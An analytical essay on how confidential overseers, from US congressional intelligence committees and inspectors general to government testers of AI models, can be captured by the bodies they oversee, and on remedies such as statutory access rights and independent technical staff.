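# Statutory access rights and independent technical staff as remedies for capture in confidential oversight

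## How confidential access can capture an overseer, and the four proposed remedies

In confidential oversight, the people who check an organisation see its secret material and may not freely publish what they learn. Democracies rely on it for their intelligence agencies. In the United States, the Senate and the House of Representatives have each had an intelligence committee since the 1970s, and both do much of their work in secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorises surveillance for foreign intelligence. Governments have recently begun to do something similar with artificial intelligence. Technical staff from a public body examine a company's most capable model, often before its release, and agree to protect the company's secrets. In the United States, companies have agreed to this testing voluntarily.

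An overseer that works in confidence cannot do its job without access to the body it oversees. If that body can grant, limit or end access at will (access by consent), the overseer has a reason to stay agreeable and quiet, because a harsh finding this year may mean no access next year. Reformers have proposed four remedies: a legal right of access, testing terms that the overseer sets, compulsory public summaries of secret findings, and technical experts who answer to the overseer.

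In the United States, officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much its disclosure would damage national security. A security clearance allows a person who has passed a background check to see material up to a given level, but only if they need it for their work. Leaking it is generally a crime. The executive branch runs the intelligence agencies and also manages classified information. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the executive branch alone controls this information. AI companies cannot classify information; they protect their secrets with contracts and trade-secret law.

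### What capture means

The idea of capture comes from the study of business regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves, and that it works mainly to their benefit. He gave the example of Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though readers have associated the article with the idea ever since.

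Later scholars thought the charge of capture had become too easy to make. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They argue that anyone who alleges it should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted from that interest towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. An industry's gain alone proves little, since drift, coincidence or error could produce the same gain. The case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former American airline regulator, seems to come closest to meeting this standard. By Stigler's count, the Board had not let in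 one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, but Carpenter and Moss doubt that anyone has proved the industry's part.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulator than without one, while under strong capture it would be better off with no regulator or a new one. They quote an 1892 letter that illustrates what strong capture might look like. In it, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' federal regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records one man's prediction and is not evidence of how the commission behaved. It is still a good description of the worst outcome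 for a secret overseer, whose mere existence can reassure a public that cannot check its work.

Neither Stigler's theory nor Olney's letter requires the regulator to believe in what it is doing. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the older account, in which some interests win because they have more at stake and organise more easily, with a newer one in which an industry's ideas gradually take over the regulator's thinking. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, explains the newer account by arguing that regulators more readily adopt the views of people whom they see as members of their own group, who have higher status, or who belong to their social circle. He relies partly on experiments, including one in which Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. He also describes a 2010 meeting at which a company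 executive mistook an official from a bank regulator for a member of the new consumer protection bureau. The official corrected him: "No, I'm one of you." Such experiments are quite different from a bank examination, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that culture decided the outcome.

Information can also lead to capture. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes interest groups that overwhelm agencies with complex material until only insiders can follow the decisions, and argues that the law encourages this excess. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley 2010) adds that an agency can take part in capture entirely in good faith, because it depends on the regulated firms for information and lacks the means to review it sceptically.

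A somewhat wider definition of capture than Carpenter and Moss's is therefore most useful for confidential oversight. From here on, an overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the body it oversees because it depends on that body, shares its outlook or relies on its information. Unlike theirs, this definition does not require intent, which makes capture easier to allege. The overseen body may also be a government agency, whereas the classic theory was about industry, though Carpenter and Moss allow that other interests can capture a regulator.

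### Why secrecy hides it

Capture is hard to establish even when an agency works in public. Bagley gives the example of the federal pipeline safety agency, whose diligence was questioned after a gas pipeline explosion in California killed eight people in September 2010. The energy industry might have captured the agency. But the agency might also have lacked money, legal powers or competent staff, or it might have been doing a reasonable job, given what it would cost to prevent every explosion. To choose among these explanations, an investigator needs to know what the industry did to influence the agency and what the agency then did, and must judge whether the agency would have acted more zealously without the pressure.

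Secrecy removes most of that evidence, because outsiders cannot see the meetings and often cannot see the findings. The public record looks the same whether a quiet overseer found nothing wrong, settled a problem privately, or lost the will to complain. A standard for the public interest may also be missing. Carpenter, in an article for ProMarket, the online publication of Chicago's Stigler Center, suggests measuring the public interest by the purposes that Congress wrote into statute. That works for an intelligence committee or an inspector with a legal mandate, but it gives little help with a testing programme that rests on a private agreement.

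Oversight without publication still has some value. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2019), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that officials who must give reasons, even in secret, decide more carefully and within tighter limits, though she calls the benefit modest. A secret overseer under some influence may well be a case of what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, worth repairing and keeping.

### Four channels and the remedy for each

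The overseen body's power to end access is its most obvious source of influence over the overseer, even if it never uses or mentions that power. The proposed remedy is a statute that requires the body to give access, enforceable by a penalty or court order. If nobody can enforce the requirement, the overseer still has to bargain for access much as before.

A body that is not allowed to refuse an overseer access can still decide what the overseer sees. The terms for testing an AI model determine which version the testers examine, how long they have, what tools and logs they can use, and who may publish the results. Some testers can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while others see much of its inner workings and training. An intelligence agency can similarly limit what its overseer sees by offering a briefing instead of the files. Poor terms are in one respect worse than a refusal,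 because an overseer knows when it has been refused but may mistake a thin test for a thorough one. One proposed remedy is therefore to let the overseer set the terms.

Control of publication is harder to remove, because the overseen body usually has a real claim to know which details would do harm. The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) that this difficulty is structural, since nobody can weigh the harm of disclosure in public without disclosing the secret. Democracies therefore leave the weighing to the executive, which he compares to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". His example is the American intelligence budget. For half a century the government refused repeated requests for even general figures because it said they would expose its sources and methods, though it did release the totals for fiscal years 1997 and 1998.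 In 2007 Congress ordered the government to publish the yearly total. A compulsory public summary applies the same idea to an overseer's findings by requiring a version with the sensitive detail removed. Sagar's objection also applies to the editing. If the overseen body decides what counts as sensitive, it keeps much of the control that the summary was supposed to take away.

The last channel is expertise. *Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks, 2020) finds that congressional committees lack strong incentives, and sometimes the deep experience, to check national security work, and that judges often doubt their own competence and defer. An overseer without expertise asks the body it oversees to explain the material, and the explanation reflects that body's view of what matters. The remedy is technical experts who answer to the overseer, either on its staff or from outside government with a security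 clearance. Without them, a right of access may produce documents that nobody on the overseer's side can interpret, which is roughly Wagner's flood. Kwak's work suggests a limit, though. The people who understand a secret programme or a new AI model have mostly trained and worked beside those who build it, and they keep the same friends and the same idea of who is clever when they change employers.

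Deeks instead looks to technology companies, states and foreign allies, which have their own information and whose cooperation the executive needs. She argues that they can push back only as long as the executive needs them. By the same reasoning, an overseer is safer when the body it oversees wants something from it.

### What a critical report costs the tester

A small model makes the fear of losing access more precise. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the works above.

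Suppose that a tester values its access to a company's products at V a year. It counts a benefit next year at a fraction d of the same benefit this year (d is called the discount factor), a benefit the year after at d², and so on. The tester has found a fault and must decide whether to publish. If it does, there is a chance p that the company ends its access for good from next year. The tester would then lose dV + d²V + d³V and so on, a series that adds up to dV/(1−d). Multiplying by the chance that this happens gives

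cost of publishing = p·d·V/(1−d).

If V is 10, d is 0.9 and p is 0.3, the lost years are worth 0.9 × 10 / 0.1 = 90, and the expected loss from publishing is 0.3 × 90 = 27, or nearly three years of access. A tester that values publication at 20, equivalent to two years of access, will therefore keep quiet.

An outsider looking for retaliation would find none, because the company has made no threat and the tester still has its access. One would expect the same clean record of cooperation whether the company was trustworthy or the tester was too frightened to publish.

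The problem is worse for a patient overseer. Lowering d to 0.5 reduces the loss from 27 to 3, so an institute that hopes for decades of cooperation has far more to lose than a contractor hired for one job.

A complete statutory right of access reduces p to zero, which removes the expected loss from publishing. If the right only prevents the company from shutting the tester out, and there is still a 0.3 chance that the company will halve the value of access by shortening the tests or supplying an older version, the expected loss is 0.3 × 45 = 13.5. The right also binds only the company. If there is a 0.1 chance that the tester's own government will dismiss it after an embarrassing report, the expected loss is 0.1 × 90 = 9 even with perfect legal access.

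A compulsory summary removes the choice in the model by requiring the tester to publish something, so the company cannot fairly treat publication as a hostile act. The pressure then shifts to the wording, and a tester with something to lose can describe a serious fault mildly.

The model also assumes that the tester recognizes faults and merely hesitates to report them. Cultural capture changes what the tester regards as a fault, and a lower p does not help with that.

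### The questions for each case

None of the four remedies addresses pressure on the overseer from its own side, such as dismissal. Bagley notes that firms can lobby legislators to cut an agency's funds until it can no longer keep up with its work. An intelligence agency or an AI company with friends in government could do the same to its overseer. Five questions therefore apply to every case, and the answers in the statute may differ from those in practice.

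1. Who can refuse access, and what happens to them if they do?
2. Who sets the terms on which the overseer examines the material?
3. Who decides on publication, including which details are too sensitive to print?
4. Who employs the experts?
5. Who can dismiss the overseer or cut its budget?

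## Staff designees on the congressional intelligence committees

Federal law requires American intelligence agencies to tell the two congressional intelligence committees what they are doing. Few bodies that oversee secret work have a stronger legal right of access. But committee members are busy politicians who need aides to read the material for them. In the Senate, each committee member chooses a cleared aide, called a staff designee, who works for that member. Members of the House committee have to rely on aides whom the committee's leaders hire.

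### What the agencies must tell Congress

When the Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, it could only declare, as "the sense of the Senate", that agencies should keep the committee informed. Congress made this a statutory duty in 1980 and rewrote it in 1991. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* now make the president responsible for keeping both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant anticipated ones. The president must also report illegal activities promptly, but does not need the committees' approval to go ahead with an operation.

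The section on *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires agency heads themselves to give either committee any material about intelligence activities that it requests for its work, including the legal basis for an activity. This duty applies only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". The general provisions narrow this exception by barring agencies from using the Act to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorised disclosure. Agencies can still dispute what due regard permits, and the statute appoints nobody to settle such disputes.

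Stricter rules apply to covert action, which is activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to approve each operation in a written "finding" and normally to report it to the committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may inform only the two leaders of each intelligence committee and the two party leaders in each chamber. The other committee members then receive a general description. Within 180 days the president must either show them the finding or give the eight leaders a written reason for continuing to restrict it.

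Most intelligence work is not covert action, and agencies have more discretion in reporting this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes an internal directive under which each agency determines which of its activities it should report. The usual 14-day deadline starts only after the agency makes that determination. For some sensitive matters, agencies brief only the two leaders of each committee, a group known as the Gang of Four. No statute provides for these briefings, though members have reportedly accepted them. Observers have described them as oral and often cursory.

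The Senate committee's legal right of access is only partly enforceable. Congress has attached a financial penalty to some duties. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a presidential finding, and since December 2024 none may spend money on a new "controlled access program", a specially restricted intelligence programme, before notifying Congress. An ordinary refusal to hand over documents carries no such penalty. The committee can issue a subpoena, but the law that allows the Senate to enforce its subpoenas in court generally excludes executive officials acting in their official capacity. The committee's remaining options are political, such as holding up money or nominations.

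### The Senate's rule

In July 2004 the September 11 commission reported that few past or present members of Congress believed that Congress oversaw intelligence well (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, 2018). That October the Senate amended S. Res. 400, which had created its intelligence committee. The current text, in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, instructs the committee to hire one employee for each member as that member's "designated representative". The committee may hire only the person the member has chosen.

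The committee pays the designee from a supplement to its budget and provides an office in its own secure space. It also decides, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, what clearance its employees need. Designees have the same access to records and databases as other staff, "as determined by the Chairman and Vice Chairman". That phrase may only confirm that designees have equal access, or it may let the two leaders decide how much access designees get.

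The resolution does not mention dismissal. *Schiff's First Order of Business for the House Intelligence Committee*, an essay in Just Security, describes the designee as someone whom the senator hires and fires. That may well be how it works, but under the *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), published in the Congressional Record, the chairman and vice chairman jointly approve staff appointments unless the committee votes on them. All staff work "for the Committee as a whole" under the two leaders' supervision, and the committee can dismiss anyone who breaks its rules or withdraw its sponsorship of that person's clearance. The designee therefore answers to both the senator and the committee, both within the Senate.

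Senators outside the committee had much less help. The highest clearance, TS/SCI, covers material that is both top secret and "sensitive compartmented information", meaning information about intelligence sources, methods or analysis. Before 2021 personal aides could not hold it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*, Senator Chris Murphy counted only 37 of 100 senators with access to an aide who held it, although about 280 Senate staff did. First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021) reported that the Senate then allowed every senator to nominate one aide to apply for it.

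### The House's arrangement

Under the House Intelligence Committee's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* for the 2025–26 Congress, the chair appoints and removes the majority's staff, while the ranking member, who leads the minority, appoints and removes the minority's. Other members do not choose any committee staff. The chair also decides which staff need to see the most restricted programmes. If the executive asks in writing to limit access to certain material, the chair may, after consulting the ranking member, withhold it from members as well as staff.

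The Senate and House committees also differ on investigations. Five senators can ask either the chairman or the vice chairman to authorise one. In the House, an investigation needs the chair's approval, and the chair may stop it at will.

| | Senate designee | House committee aide | House personal aide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the aide? | The member | The chair or ranking member | The member |
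| Who pays? | The committee | The committee | The member's office |
| Who can dismiss the aide? | The member, by Just Security's account; the committee for breaking its rules | The chair or ranking member | The member |
| Can the aide see the committee's secret files? | Yes, on the same footing as other staff, subject to the leaders' decisions | Yes, with the chair deciding on the most restricted programmes | Not without the committee's permission |

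House members have tried to change this for a decade. In March 2016 eight Democrats on the committee asked for $125,000 for clearance reviews of personal staff but did not get it (Roll Call, *Staff security clearances may vex House Intelligence members*, 2019). Their letter asked for "equal footing" with the Senate (The Intercept, *House Intel Panel Pushes for Staff Access to Classified Information*, 2016). Mandy Smithberger of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told a House committee that many members without such aides were overseeing the executive "blindfolded" (*Testimony of Mandy Smithberger*, 2019). In March 2026 the American Governance Institute was still asking for one aide with TS/SCI clearance per House member (*FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals*, 2026).

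A cleared personal aide would be cheaper than a Senate-style designee, because the member already employs the aide. Just Security recommended this option for the House committee's 22 members, doubting that the House would pay for 22 more committee staff. Adam Schiff, who became chairman in 2019, called the idea appealing but noted that clearance would not automatically give the aides access. Current House rules also forbid members to share classified committee material with people outside the committee, except in listed cases. Reformers would therefore have to change the committee's rules as well as the clearance policy before aides could see the committee's files.

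### The detention study as a test of staff capacity

The Senate committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme is the best evidence that staff make a difference to oversight. The CIA had run the programme since 2002 but briefed only the committee's leaders until September 2006, when it briefed the full committee. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate. Its staff examined about 6 million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of over 6,000 pages, which the committee adopted in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6. A declassified summary of roughly 500 pages followed in December 2014.

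According to the summary, the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of whom did not meet its own standard for detention, though it had told Congress and others that the total was below 100. Staff also checked 20 of the successes that the CIA had most often credited to its harsh interrogations. They compared what the agency had told its overseers with the cables and emails its officers had written at the time, and rejected its account of all 20. Staff could not have found these discrepancies from briefings alone, because the briefings were what they were checking.

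At one minute a page and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need 50 years to read 6 million pages, and 15 senators dividing the work would each need more than three years with no time for anything else. Software and sampling reduce the burden, but a committee with full legal access to those records and no staff would have learned very little from them.

The CIA disputed many of the conclusions but accepted some of the criticism. Republicans on the committee, who had withdrawn from the work in 2009, objected that the staff had interviewed no CIA officers. A criminal investigation had made new interviews difficult, so the staff used records of earlier ones. The lack of new interviews weakens the staff's judgements about motive and, to a lesser extent, their comparison of documents.

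The committee also did not control the terms of the work. CIA contractors screened the documents before staff read them at a CIA facility, on computers that the CIA supplied and later searched. The White House withheld more than 9,000 documents while it considered claiming executive privilege.

The Senate did not use its own power to publish the report. Under S. Res. 400, the committee can vote to disclose secret information, and the president then has five days to object in writing. If the president objects, the full Senate can meet in closed session and approve the disclosure anyway. In April 2014 the committee instead asked the executive branch to declassify its summary, and the two argued for months about what to black out. The full report remained secret.

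The study is also only indirect evidence about designees. Its main investigators were committee aides working under the chairman, Dianne Feinstein, who wanted the work done and defended it against the CIA. Nothing in the record shows that 15 aides, each working for a different member, would have managed it. The case supports the narrower claim that cleared readers who answer to the overseer can find what the overseen body has left out.

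### Numbers, experience and turnover

Published figures are more informative about Congress in general than about intelligence staff. The Congressional Research Service counts 4,916 Senate staff in 1987 and 6,019 in 2022, and staff shifted from committees to senators' personal offices. For most of that period, the growth was therefore in offices whose aides could not hold the top intelligence clearance. According to Just Security, the House Intelligence Committee's budget rose by 31 per cent in 2017, but two years later Smithberger reported that the committee's leaders in both parties considered its resources inadequate.

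Members' own experience affects how much they need from staff. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that Congress had weakened its own intelligence oversight, partly through term limits that removed members as they began to understand the work. She also argued that voters gave members little reason to specialise in it. The Senate abolished its limit in the 2004 reform, while the House kept one. When members rotate, long-serving aides supply much of a committee's memory. Designees may not, since they may leave with their senator and a new member can bring a new aide. Advocates of designees tend to overlook this advantage of permanent committee staff.

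### Who understands the technology

A designee may be a lawyer, a former campaign worker or an engineer, because the Senate's rules leave the choice to the member. The rules require the committee to have some staff who can audit agency programmes and have suitable training or experience, but none of them has to understand cryptography, satellites or machine learning.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study scientific and technical questions for its committees. The office produced about 750 reports before a new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995. Although it did not oversee intelligence, its closure left committees more reliant on agencies and contractors to explain their own systems.

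The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would be an obvious substitute if it had access to intelligence programmes. In 2010 Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on the office's access, after consulting its head. The resulting Intelligence Community Directive 114 tells agencies to cooperate in general but largely closes their core work to the auditors, including collection operations, analysis, counterintelligence and funding, though agencies may make exceptions case by case. The head of the overseen agencies therefore set the terms of the audits, and the justification for the restrictions was that the intelligence committees already oversee this work. That justification is less convincing because the committees lack comparable auditors.

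Attempts to rebuild capacity have had mixed results. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a science and technology team, and a House bill offered $6 million to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. In June 2025 House appropriators voted 34 to 28 for a bill that would have cut GAO's own budget by nearly half, according to Roll Call's *House appropriators approve legislative branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025). The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Legislative Branch Summary*, a partisan document, warns that the next year's bill would eliminate more than 1,000 GAO jobs. Even from proposed cuts, a non-partisan auditor can see how much its position depends on the legislators it serves.

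In 2015, former staff of the Church Committee, the 1970s Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, asked whether Congress had enough people even to evaluate the reports it received from other watchdogs (Common Dreams, *New Reforms*, 2015). Designees help evaluate those reports, but they cannot replace an engineering team.

### Objections to more cleared aides

The oldest worry about giving congressional staff access to intelligence is leaks. In 1978 the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, sought to reduce the number of congressional aides with top clearances, then 431, and agreed on quotas with the Speaker of the House. Turner refused access to members' personal staff but made an exception for aides to congressional leaders, who "receive sensitive intelligence on a regular basis and require staff assistance". Just Security points out that this description also fits every member of an intelligence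 committee.

The number of people with clearances also weakens the objection. In October 2017 about 1.2 million people, roughly half of them contractors, had access to top secret information. That is more than 4,000 for each of the 280 Senate aides in Murphy's count. This comparison somewhat understates the risk from aides, since a committee aide may see secrets from many agencies. Still, the best-known recent scandal did not involve a designee. James Wolfe, the Senate committee's long-serving security director, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information.

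Partisanship is a more serious problem. An aide who owes the job to one senator has reason to look for findings that help that senator, and a committee whose 15 members each have their own researcher could find it harder to agree on facts. The Senate's rules discourage this by requiring committee staff to help the minority as fully as the majority. But a single staff can be partisan too, as Republicans said of the detention study, and when the chair controls that staff, other members have less chance of checking its work. I expect designees would make disagreements more frequent but better informed, which is a reasonable trade-off for a body that meets in secret and has no outside critics.

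Hiring from the agencies creates a subtler problem. Former spies often work for the House committee, according to Just Security. They know which files exist and which answers are evasive, but they may also share the agencies' outlook, the cultural capture that Kwak describes among bank regulators. Neither committee's staff rules impose a waiting period on former agency employees. Both committees may also borrow current agency employees, though the Senate committee needs the agency's consent. The digital-rights group EFF warned before the 2017 Congress that the House committee was at constant risk of becoming captive to the agencies. Separate appointments reduce that risk a little, because a sceptical member can choose an aide from elsewhere, but they don't prevent another member from choosing one who is friendly to the agencies.

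### What a designee adds to a right to documents

The statutory duty to hand over documents mostly depends on a request, and a committee can only request what it suspects exists. A designee who reads the files every week can follow a reference in one cable to another, or notice that this year's briefing contradicts last year's. Members rarely have time to do this themselves, so the designee helps them work out what to request.

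A designee also gives a member private advice. A senator who doubts an agency's account can raise the doubt with an aide the senator chose, while a House member has to raise it with an aide whom the chair or ranking member can remove and who may have good reason to keep relations with the agency smooth. In the previous section's model, an aide with less to lose from an awkward finding is more likely to report it to at least one member.

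None of this helps when the executive restricts a briefing to the leaders. In 2003, for example, Senator Jay Rockefeller could not consult his staff about a secret surveillance programme after such a briefing. An ordinary member's designee can do no more in these cases, because the member receives only the general description that the law requires for covert action, and may not receive even that for other activities.

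## Inspectors general and the dispute over "all records"

An inspector general works inside an intelligence agency and has a legal right to read its files, while a staff designee has to ask for them. Congress created the office in the Inspector General Act of 1978, and every cabinet department now has one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Inspectors General* (2016), inspectors general combat waste, fraud and abuse in their own agencies, partly by publishing audits.

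The president appoints the inspectors general of the large departments with the Senate's consent. They work under the general supervision of the agency head, who normally may not stop them from starting or finishing an inquiry. Twice a year they report to the agency head, who must forward the report to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change it. The deadline is seven days for reports of especially serious problems.

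Each inspector general hires auditors, investigators and lawyers who answer to that office. The office can subpoena documents from contractors and other outsiders, though most inspectors general cannot force a former official to testify. They don't need a subpoena for their own agency's documents, because the 1978 Act gave them access to "all records" relating to the agency's programmes. They can recommend changes but cannot order them.

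### How "all records" came to exclude some

Until 2010 the FBI generally gave the Justice Department's inspector general the records it requested, even very sensitive ones. The FBI's lawyers then decided that several secrecy laws might forbid this, although Congress had not changed those laws. POGO's *IG Independence Protected by Passage of Empowerment Act* describes how the Justice Department and other agencies began to vet and redact documents before handing them over, which slowed the inspectors general down.

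The dispute centred on three laws. The Federal Wiretap Act restricts who may see the contents of intercepted calls. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure protects the secrecy of the grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. Section 626 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act forbids the FBI to pass on consumer credit information obtained with a national security letter, a demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. Each law has exceptions, but none of the exceptions mentions inspectors general. Perkins and Uriarte (2015), testifying to the Senate for the FBI and the Justice Department, said that Congress had written such elaborate limits because the information was so sensitive.

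Under a procedure that the U.S. Department of Justice adopted in April 2015, officials could still disclose the protected material to the inspector general for "qualifying" reviews. But the department decided which reviews qualified, so the inspector general's access to these records now depended on the department's consent rather than on a statutory right.

In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice the executive branch treats as binding, upheld the limits. It concluded that officials could disclose the protected information in "many, but not all" of the inspector general's reviews, because the general words of the 1978 Act did not override the specific limits in the three laws (DOJ Office of Legal Counsel, 2015). Government Executive's *Inspectors General Lose Bid to Expand Access to Agency Documents* (2015) reports that the opinion barred disclosures that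 had an "attenuated or no connection" with the department's criminal law enforcement. Disclosure for a review of how agents ran a drug investigation would presumably have been allowed, while disclosure for an audit of the department's finances might not have been.

Congress had already tried to prevent this with a rider, or condition, on the department's 2015 funding that barred the department from spending money to deny the inspector general timely access to its records. The Office of Legal Counsel held that the rider did not override the three laws either.

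The opinion had some merit, since lawyers often treat a specific statute as an exception to a general one, and grand jury secrecy protects witnesses and people who are never charged. But the inspector general's staff are also Justice Department employees and have to protect the same secrets. The 1978 Act also contains an express security exception for the Justice Department, which suggests that Congress had written down the limits it wanted. The inspector general's office replied in *DOJ OIG Releases Statement Regarding OLC’s July 23, 2015 Opinion* (2015) that the opinion undermined its independence and contradicted the Act's express language. Von Spakovsky and Seibler objected in *The Obama Administration’s Defiance of Inspectors General*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that officials could now escape an investigation by claiming that the records were protected.

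Several agencies also cited the opinion when they withheld or delayed records, according to the office of Chuck Grassley, the Republican senator who championed the legislative fix.

### The wording that restored access

Congress first tried a more explicit rider, which barred the department in fiscal 2016 from denying access under any provision of law unless that provision expressly referred to the inspector general and expressly limited the right of access. This time the department's lawyers accepted the change. DOJ Office of Legal Counsel's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) concluded that the department "may (and must)" disregard the three secrecy laws, but only for the rest of that fiscal year.

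The permanent fix used nearly the same wording. A House bill printed in the Congressional Record (2016) that June gave inspectors general timely access to all records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", except a law that expressly names an inspector general and limits that access. Both chambers passed a successor bill by unanimous consent, and it became law on 16 December 2016 as the Inspector General Empowerment Act. The inspectors general's council, CIGIE, explained in *Congress Passes the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016) that the access provision was necessary because several agencies had withheld records from inspectors general since 2010.

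Under the 2015 opinion, the inspector general needed a clear sign that Congress had meant "all records" to include wiretaps and grand jury papers. Under the new wording, an agency that wants to withhold a record must find a law that mentions inspectors general and restricts their access. Any new right of access can run into the same problem, because other laws already protect most secret material, including companies' trade secrets.

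Inspectors general outside the Justice Department still need the attorney general's approval to see grand jury material. The Act also sets no penalty for officials who refuse or delay access, so an inspector general's main recourse is to complain to the agency's head and to Congress. The right of access is therefore only partly enforceable, like the Senate committee's right to documents.

### When an agency head can stop an inquiry

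The law lets the heads of some departments stop an inspector general's inquiry. The conditions differ by department, but in each case Congress must be told.

| Who can stop an inquiry | On what grounds | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| The defense secretary | To preserve national security interests, in inquiries that involve operational plans, intelligence or similar matters | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
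| The CIA director | To protect vital national security interests | The director's reasons, sent to the intelligence committees within seven days |
| The attorney general | To prevent disclosure of listed sensitive matters or significant harm to national interests | The attorney general's written reasons, which the inspector general forwards within 30 days |

The Treasury and Homeland Security departments have similar exceptions. These leave the decision with the body being overseen, much as intelligence agencies decide what "due regard" for their sources lets them withhold from Congress. Under these exceptions, though, a named official has to take responsibility for a refusal, and Congress learns of it. The FBI's secrecy-law argument had an effect similar to a refusal without anyone having to use this power.

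An inspector general subject to such an exception can still embarrass the agency. In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched the computers Senate staff were using for the detention study.

### What inspectors general found in the FBI's files

The Justice Department's inspector general has the best public record of using this access to review secret surveillance. One of the most important reviews covered the FBI's use of national security letters. Congress ordered it in 2006, when renewing the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it had passed after the September 11 attacks.

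The resulting March 2007 report drew on 293 letters in 77 case files at four FBI field offices. In 17 of the files, or 22 per cent, investigators found at least one possible violation that the FBI had not identified. The FBI had identified only 26 possible violations across the whole bureau in three years, during which it made about 143,000 requests. Four offices are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole bureau, but they showed that the FBI's own count was far too low. The investigators also found more than 700 letters in which the FBI had asked telephone companies for records by claiming an emergency, sometimes when there was none. National security letters covered some consumer credit records, the same kind of information that the FBI later argued it could withhold from the inspector general.

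In December 2019 the inspector general published a review of the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved all four of the FBI's applications for the surveillance. Investigators interviewed more than 100 people, examined over a million documents and found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, some of which left out information that weakened the case against Page. The investigators found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open its investigation. Judges who had seen only the applications could not have found most of the errors, because the missing facts were in the FBI's files.

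The inspector general then checked whether the Page case was exceptional. Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) reports that the office selected 29 other applications from eight field offices, but the FBI could not find the supporting documents for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or inadequately supported statements, with an average of about 20 per application. The Justice Department later told the court that only a few of the errors were material. The follow-up showed that careless record-keeping was widespread, but not that the FBI regularly left out facts as important as those in the Page case.

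### The 2025 review of Section 702 searches

The October 2025 review was less probing. It concerned Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. The collection also picks up Americans' communications with those foreigners, and the FBI can search the results for an American's name or telephone number. Each search must be reasonably likely, based on specific facts, to retrieve foreign intelligence.

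The FBI had broken this rule on a large scale. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division found tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 to 2021 in which agents had run many names at once. The division and the FBI did not always agree on the rule itself. *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), from the privacy group EPIC, describes an audit in which an inspector general blamed such disagreements and poor communication for long delays in telling the surveillance court about violations.

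In April 2024, Congress tightened the rules on FBI searches for Americans' information and gave the inspector general 545 days to report on the results. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) covers the first year, when the FBI recorded about 9,089 such searches. Of these, 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. Sixty-eight of the 127 did not meet the legal standard for a search. Of those 68, 37 were typing errors, and in another 18 the user lacked sufficient facts to justify the search.

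The inspector general's staff did not judge any of these searches themselves. They relied on the National Security Division, whose lawyers had reviewed every search that the FBI labelled as concerning an American. They had reason to, since the division has the department's experts on the subject and had exposed most of the earlier violations. But it is part of the same department as the FBI, and a second review of a sample would have taken little work. If the division's lawyers had wrongly approved one search in 20, a random sample of 300 would have contained about 15 mistakes.

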